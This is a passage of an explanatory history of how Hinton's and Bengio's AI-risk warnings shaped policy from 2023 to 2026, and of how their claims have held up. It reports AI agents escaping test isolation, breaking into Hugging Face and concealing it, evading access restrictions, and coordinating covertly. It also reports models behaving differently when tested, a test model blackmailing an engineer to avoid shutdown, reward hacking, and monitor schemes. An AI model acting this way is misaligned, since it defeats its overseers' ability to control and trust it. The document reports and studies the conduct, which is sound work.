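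Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised this in its election platform, saying the order hindered innovation. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

### Britain's turn towards frontier risk

Britain was moving in Bengio's direction before he had any part in it. In March 2023 the government published a plan for light regulation with no new regulator. On 24 April, a week before the news about Hinton, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called for a slowdown in a *Financial Times* essay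 in mid-April, in charge of the taskforce.

Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement came during these events, and they must have made it easier for a prime minister to talk about extinction without sounding odd. But company chiefs with direct access to Sunak were telling him the same thing, and Hogarth had published his warning before Hinton resigned.

Bengio's role grew once the turn was under way. In July he told the US Senate that the British taskforce was a good example of how to start, and in September he joined the taskforce's advisory board. At Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models.

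The declaration was not binding. The Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Hinton also told the BBC in May 2024 that he had recommended a universal basic income to officials in Downing Street because he expected AI to take many ordinary jobs, but no British government has adopted one.

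### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the government commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

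Bengio and a group of independent experts review published research and write the report. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Without that step, the AI report is quicker to write and harder for a government to weaken, but no government has to accept its findings. The writers also make no policy recommendations.

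The first edition, written by 96 experts, covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. It divides the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. Most of it reviews the evidence about each, and it concludes that future progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. On loss of control, it reports that some experts consider it implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio is among the more worried experts, so the report evidently reflects more than his own opinion.

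It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act before the evidence is clear may make rules that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while those that wait for proof may face the danger unprepared. Bengio had made much the same point in his August 2023 essay, using the story of Szilard and Fermi, but the report leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

The second edition has over 100 authors and concludes that AI abilities have improved rapidly, particularly in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. The chair's office reports in its press release, International AI Safety Report (2026), that in 2025 the leading systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Several companies added safeguards to new models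 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But systems still failed at some tasks that look simple.

The report also finds that some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently when they are, so a model that passes a safety test may be less safe than its score suggests. It still judges that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control, although they are improving in relevant areas.

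Bengio goes further when he speaks for himself. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him saying that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and that risk management was progressing much more slowly than AI. He thought this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

Governments have not done much with the report yet. The first edition was meant to inform the Paris summit, but Vance dismissed worries about safety there, and the American and British governments declined to sign the summit's declaration. Bengio did not expect a treaty from the next summit, in India, either. His link to the report is as strong as any in this history, since the British government chose him by name, but a law that resulted from the report is much harder to find.

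Even Bengio's appointment as chair may not have depended on his change of mind. He was already one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Britain would have wanted somebody like him anyway. His reversal probably helped, because he cared enough about the subject to spend years on it and could say he had once been sceptical. A government that wanted to look neutral might equally have preferred a chair who had not signed the pause letter.

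### The Science paper of 2024

On 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI summit opened in Seoul, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors. The co-authors included Stuart Russell, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died in March. A draft had been online since October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit.

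The paper was more specific than either of the 2023 letters. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and called for large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for governments to require registration of the most advanced systems, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Companies would have to show that a system was safe before going ahead, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, instead of leaving regulators to prove it dangerous.

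Their most original idea was to write rules that take effect automatically. A government would decide in advance what to require if an AI system reached a certain level of ability. Strict rules would apply at once if progress was fast, and relax if it slowed. People who disagree about timelines can accept the same rule, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2080 loses little by agreeing to conditions for it now.

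In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The promise resembles the paper's proposal, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic had published a similar policy in September 2023, before the draft of the paper appeared. No government has required anyone to spend a third of a research budget on safety.

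### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024, and an arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it.

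Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders on 7 August in support of the bill. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The state senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so the letter was part of the fight over whether the state assembly and Governor Gavin Newsom would approve it.

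Other researchers fought just as hard against the bill. LeCun argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, because no company can be responsible for everything others do with its models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled photographs had made the 2012 breakthrough possible, worried about open models, whose weights anybody can download. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so she thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing such models, and that universities and small firms would suffer.

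Her objection points to a real conflict. In 2023 Bengio had asked the Senate to restrict access to the weights of very capable models to licensed people and organisations. If he is right that a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, nobody can make an open model reliably safe after its release. But the restriction would also shut out most of the academics who want to study whether the best systems are safe.

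Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group to advise him on what to do instead.

Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which followed much of that group's advice. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. The law doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it leaves out the earlier bill's liability provisions. It does define catastrophic risk, and the definition includes a model that escapes its developer's control and causes many deaths or very large losses.

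The converts lost the argument over SB 1047 but got part of what they wanted through a group led by one of the bill's opponents. They had helped make SB 1047 famous, and the second bill probably would not exist without it. However, Wiener wrote both bills, and the Center for AI Safety was involved before Hinton and Bengio signed anything.

### Did the warnings serve large companies?

Like Andrew Ng, LeCun suspected that large companies stood to gain from fear of extinction. If regulators required a licence that cost $5 million a year in audits and legal fees, a company that spends $1 billion on training models would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million would lose half its money. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

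The suspicion that the largest companies wanted strict safety rules to protect them from competition was reasonable at the time, since Altman had just asked Congress for licences. SB 1047 was later a rough test of it. The bill would have covered those companies and exempted nearly all start-ups, so if they had wanted such protection, they should have been enthusiastic. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

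This doesn't fully answer the criticism. A company may favour rules that it helps to write in Washington while opposing rules in California that expose it to lawsuits. Restrictions on open weights, whatever their intent, would also help companies that sell access to closed models.

Bengio anticipated the problem in his Senate testimony, where he asked how governments could regulate access without concentrating power in a few companies. He proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, with public funding or a public mission. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, but the proposal makes it hard to portray him as an industry spokesman.

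### Hinton's briefing to Congress in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide it. Hinton went to the Capitol on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that Sanders had invited him, Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra to speak for an hour. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that because this was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody testified under oath and there is no official record.

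Afterwards, reporters asked Hinton how long Congress had left to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. He did not explain the one-year deadline, so the figure is best read as a measure of his alarm.

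Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior independent species would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress was not ready to look for a global solution. He had his own bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected.

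The order of events suggests that Hinton was supporting a movement that had already begun. Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, had introduced another "kill switch" bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to be able to shut down their most capable models, and let the government order a shutdown. By 4 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described the plan that day and noted that the Senate was still on holiday.

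The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reports that Bengio similarly thought regulation might be approaching a turning point, and pointed to safety incidents and warnings from people inside the industry. For three years legislators had heard about AI escaping human control, and now they could read about a case in which something like it had happened on a small scale.

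On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also calls for licences, compulsory liability insurance and reports of all security incidents. Insurers would charge companies with riskier systems more, though it isn't clear how an insurer could price a disaster that has never happened or pay for one that kills millions.

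He also told people who suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt that he understood their distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. This is a better answer than any he could have given in 2023, because it doesn't depend on trusting him or the companies.

Much of what Bengio asked for was already on his list from July 2023, which suggests how little of it the American government had adopted. Governments have been more willing to fund his research than to impose the rules he proposed. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given his research institute 300 million Canadian dollars.

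### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with more than 20 other people, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Those three signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). LeCun was not involved. The paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026), argues that AI may soon take over the work of improving AI, and that years of progress might then take months or less.

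Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. If a system could do their job, its owner could run many copies and add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would build a better system, which would then do the same. Whether this process speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. For example, suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and that each new generation doubles the effective number of researchers:

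each step 1.5 times as hard: 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5

each step 3 times as hard: 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 18 months, then 27, then about 40

In the first case, any number of generations could in theory fit into four years. In the second, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and acknowledges that a shortage of computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion. It does offer some evidence that the first stage has begun. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, though this is the company's own measurement.

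The paper calls on governments to put auditors inside the leading AI companies and make these companies report how much of their research is automated. It also suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, doing research on computers that are cut off from the internet, and making international agreements to slow down if necessary. It calls for emergency plans for cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control over AI.

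These proposals are stronger than those in the *Science* paper, and remarkably, senior people at the companies signed them. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let independent evaluators in, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, so one should be careful about crediting the proposals with results. A company can dismiss an auditor it has invited, which is why the proposals call for governments to supervise the arrangement.

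### A ban in Congress

Sanders and Casar published the text of their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News compares to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). Members of the British parliament were also seeking a ban.

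The bill goes well beyond anything Bengio asked the Senate for in 2023, but it resembles the prohibition that he and Hinton called for in October 2025. A court would have difficulty applying the bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes the bill's notion of superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Regulators would have to decide whether a system that already beats people at many tasks met that description, possibly before its training had finished.

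On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that he was no expert but listened to experts, and asked Congress to do the same. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction, and Bengio's statement that "we're playing with fire", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The speech is direct evidence that a legislator used the converts' authority to argue for a law, but weaker evidence that they gave him the idea, since he had been warning for years that AI would destroy jobs and concentrate power, and he also quoted Amodei and Elon Musk.

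Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the new Congress meets. The Democrats did very well in November's elections, but Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* why that may not be enough. They will have 56 senators and at least 250 members of the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over four Republicans. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

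Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks some smaller measures might get that many votes. His examples include whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting, both of which Hinton and Bengio had asked for in *Science* in 2024.

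## Have the reasons they gave in 2023 held up?

Bengio's statement that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable has held up best of the claims he and Hinton made in 2023. In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' computers without permission. It is too early to test the forecast of human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, but progress has been fast enough to keep it plausible. The evidence on misuse, jobs and false content is mixed. Both men now expect the danger sooner than they did in 2023, and each has proposed a way to reduce it.

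### Is human-level AI on schedule?

The 2023 forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. It would be wrong if human-level AI arrived in 2027 or in 2050. For now, people can only judge the forecast by how fast AI is improving.

Some of the fastest progress has been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two tests were slightly different, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and Tier 4 had gone from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score,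 but even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 58%.

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures progress differently. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years after GPT-4 came out, it was at least 16 hours:

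16 hours ÷ 3.5 minutes ≈ 274, or about 8 doublings

36 months ÷ 8 doublings = 4.5 months per doubling

Bengio had quoted a doubling time of seven months in an April 2025 TED talk (reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*), so the pace has probably picked up. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, though that is only about six weeks of progress at the current pace. A bigger limitation is that a worker who fails half the time is not much use in many jobs, and few jobs have tests of success as clear as those in METR's tasks.

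Many experts still expect AGI to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the experts' date implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. But the survey's definition of AGI requires it to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years without making AI any safer. The Institute also thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

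Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, expects it much sooner. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture he gave in Toronto in November. He argued that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He said the same could happen in machine learning, which is messier but similar. If progress continues as it has since 2018, he said, billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything within four years.

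Some of the claims behind this excitement are unconfirmed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, but other mathematicians had not yet verified the proof.

### Do digital networks learn better than brains?

This was the question that most alarmed Hinton in 2023, and nobody has settled it since.

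Companies have made models much more capable, but the models still need far more data than children do, and the gap has grown. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion word fragments, 50 times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Copies of a model still pool their weights mainly during training. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another got out of that isolation. METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, pooling what they found much as a team of people would, only faster. So agents could coordinate on a large scale without pooling weights, the advantage that had worried Hinton most.

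### Did scaling alone close the reasoning gap?

In 2023 Bengio hoped that his GFlowNets would supply what GPT-4 still lacked for System 2 reasoning.

The models were missing something, but the leading companies found another way to supply it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains that models first learn to imitate human writing and now go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In part of that stage, they write out a private "chain of thought" for problems whose answers a computer can check.

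Suppose a model tries to solve an equation 100 times and gets the right answer 8 times. The training software makes the steps in those 8 attempts more probable and the steps in the other 92 less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the equation. After many thousands of problems, the model more often does things that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach.

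So bigger networks and more text did not close the gap on their own. However, reinforcement learning was an old method, and OpenAI had already used it to improve GPT-4's behavior. This is some evidence against the view that human-level reasoning would require a deep new idea. Bengio correctly predicted that machines' reasoning would soon improve a lot, but he was apparently wrong about the method.

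How much of the gap remains is disputed. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly hard logic puzzles, and the models failed on the hardest ones. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton about this in July 2025, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Hinton answered that a young person who solves easy problems and gives up on very hard ones can still reason, just not very well. That is a fair answer to the claim that the models can't reason at all, but it doesn't show that they will reason well enough to be dangerous.

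The second stage of training also works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics. Progress is less clear where success is a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

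### Has AI made it easier to do serious harm?

Bengio warned in 2023 that AI could reduce the skill a malicious person needs to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the most direct test so far, was a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biological tasks relevant to working with viruses. Some could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

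This is less reassuring than it looks, because the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and a gap that size can easily arise by chance. The people with AI also did slightly better on most individual tasks. So the trial counts against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into an expert, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

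Nobody seems to have published a similar trial of the 2026 models, and their developers are more worried. In June 2026, Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Bengio had mainly feared individuals. Well-resourced groups are a different danger because they could already do a lot of harm.

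The evidence is stronger for hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale, and it restricts who can use the model's full hacking abilities. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement, and a company can gain from making its product sound powerful, though restricting the product also reduces sales.

### Have AI systems escaped control?

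In 2023 neither Hinton nor Bengio could point to a real system that had tried to gain power or escape its limits. By late 2026, AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems in several cases.

The best-known incident is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they got out of the test environment, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a newer model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

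Bengio thinks such behaviour follows from the way companies train agents. Cheating often earns a reward, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely. Training can also favour staying in operation and gaining control without anyone asking for them, for the reason Russell gave in 2019. Models also learn from human writing, in which self-preservation is a common theme. Bengio says that words such as "seek" and "try" are only shorthand, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument doesn't require the systems to have experiences.

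Since 2023, companies have trained language models to use software and carry out long tasks, because customers will pay for it. The same kind of training that improved the models' reasoning may have made agents harder to control.

One of Hinton's favourite examples is a test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He said nobody had trained it to do this and that it had worked out that blackmail was a good policy. But Anthropic had invented the company and the engineer, and had designed the situation to leave Claude few alternatives. Claude may have been continuing a familiar kind of story more than working out how to survive, though the harm to a real engineer would be much the same either way.

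The break-ins are better evidence because the targets were real. In his November lectures, collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano says he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, and OpenAI had also set the agents a hacking task, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if their task had been to book flights.

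Sceptics can draw the more hopeful conclusion that security failures will give people plenty of chances to learn and fight back. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert who once worried about AI doom but no longer does, says he expects this in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. His view is close to what LeCun told Russell in 2019, and it fits the facts so far, since the damage was limited and companies stopped some of their work. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls, so people had noticed the earlier mistake without learning how to prevent the next one.

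Some evidence also suggests that the problem grows with ability. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because a weaker model might start the same attack and fail to finish it.

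### What happened to jobs and the truth?

Hinton also had more ordinary worries in 2023. He told Metz that AI might take away more than drudge work, and that most people would "not be able to know what is true anymore".

He had been too early about jobs before. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He told Thompson in 2025 that he had been wrong by about a factor of three, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are. That correction moves the forecast to about 2031, so it can't be judged yet. A machine that reads scans well doesn't necessarily replace a doctor, who also talks to patients and takes responsibility for mistakes.

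The best recent figures support both sides. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". Companies may be hiring fewer beginners without dismissing many experienced workers. Hinton's longer-term argument is that when machines replaced physical labour, people could move to mental work, and he asks what they will have left once machines replace that too. The employment figures don't yet settle that question.

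False content made with AI has done less visible damage than Hinton feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London looked for AI-made fakes during the British and European elections of 2024 and found no evidence that the fakes had changed any result. But fakes can also do harm outside elections, and this research didn't cover how many people have lost money to scams that use cloned voices.

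AI has turned out to be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This supports Hinton's other argument, that a clever machine might talk people out of switching it off, more than his fear about false news, because true arguments can persuade too. But it is much easier to persuade someone to give to charity than to hand over control.

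### Hinton's estimates and his maternal machines

Hinton now thinks an AI disaster could come much sooner than he once did. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he used to think a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). In November he told Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) reports that he also thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

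His probability has hardly moved. In July 2025, he accepted a figure of 20% for the next 20 years. In the BBC interview, after the Hugging Face break-in and with a shorter timeline, he called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate and said it would be silly to put it at only 1%. If he were calculating these numbers from evidence, they should probably have gone up, but he had told Thompson that they were "all just gut feelings".

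Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's estimate unscientific and harmful. Hinton defends it in Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), saying he uses numbers only to convey that the risk is serious. If someone tells you a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you don't get on. Huang is right that there is no scientific basis for choosing 10% over 5%, but that doesn't justify taking the risk. A better reply to Hinton would be that avoiding the risk also means giving up benefits, such as medicines that AI might have helped to discover.

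At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Hinton proposed a way for people to survive alongside more intelligent machines. He said that keeping AI submissive would not work, because it would be clever enough to get round the rules. MaData, a Greek news site, reports that he wanted developers to give it something like "maternal instincts" instead, so that it would care about people even when it was much more powerful than they were. He said a mother and her baby, his example since 2015, were the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

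Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build this instinct. He also answered the worry that a machine might remove it. A mother who could switch off her love for her baby, he argued, would mostly not want to, because she doesn't want the baby to die. That reasoning is sound, but a machine with bad goals would have the same reason to keep them. So developers would have to get the instinct right before the machine became too capable to correct.

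By October 2026 Hinton seemed less sure of this answer. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relays a Spanish report that he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can rewrite their own code. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that no researcher has a reliable method for making such systems put people first.

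A mother's care is also a strange model for control, because a baby can get fed by crying but doesn't decide where the family lives. If the machines were good mothers, people might be safe and well looked after but have little say in what happened to them. Mothers also favour their own children, so developers would need to specify which people the machines should treat as their children.

LeCun responded that he had for years recommended building objectives such as empathy and obedience into the machine, and that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of this. The two men still disagree about how hard it is. Other critics object to the language. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. Hinton goes further than most by arguing that some current systems may already have subjective experiences,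 but his warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine could care for people or harm them without feeling anything.

### Bengio's Scientist AI and his return of hope

Bengio would rather build an AI with no goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero in Montreal to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it launched with $40 million from philanthropists. Scientist AI would try to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, giving probabilities where it was uncertain, but it would not act on the world or try to please its users. Bengio told a World Economic Forum podcast that he had concentrated on what he sees as the source of the trouble, which is that current systems have goals nobody gave them.

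In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposes using such a system for research and for monitoring agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The monitor would have no goals, so it wouldn't benefit from letting the agent cheat.

But the limit has to be very low. Suppose the software allows any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions just under it:

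1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The agent would then probably cause serious harm even if every estimate was correct. The monitor would have to judge whole plans as well as single steps, which is harder because it requires predicting further ahead. It would also have to recognise harms unlike any in its training data.

For a time this work made Bengio much more hopeful. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophe shared his confidence. He also did not think technology would be enough, because someone could use even a safe system to dominate others. LawZero therefore has a board, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president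 of the Carnegie Endowment, to help decide whom to work with and how to share the results.

Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it may come too late, because the leading companies are moving so fast and keeping up with them is so expensive, as Wiblin put to Bengio in an April 2026 interview. Canada and Germany have since given Bengio's institute, LawZero, far more than it started with, but still very little compared with what the companies spend.

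The events of the summer seem to have made Bengio take this objection more seriously. On 16 September, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We're losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported that he wanted safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. In November he said he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he did before the Hugging Face break-in, and that LawZero had switched to goals it could reach sooner. LawZero now wants to show that developers can train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating.

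He explained the idea in CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Companies currently train AI like drivers who earn rewards for arriving early, and then put speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Bengio wants drivers who believe that God is always watching. (The comparison is not perfect, because a driver could lose his faith.)

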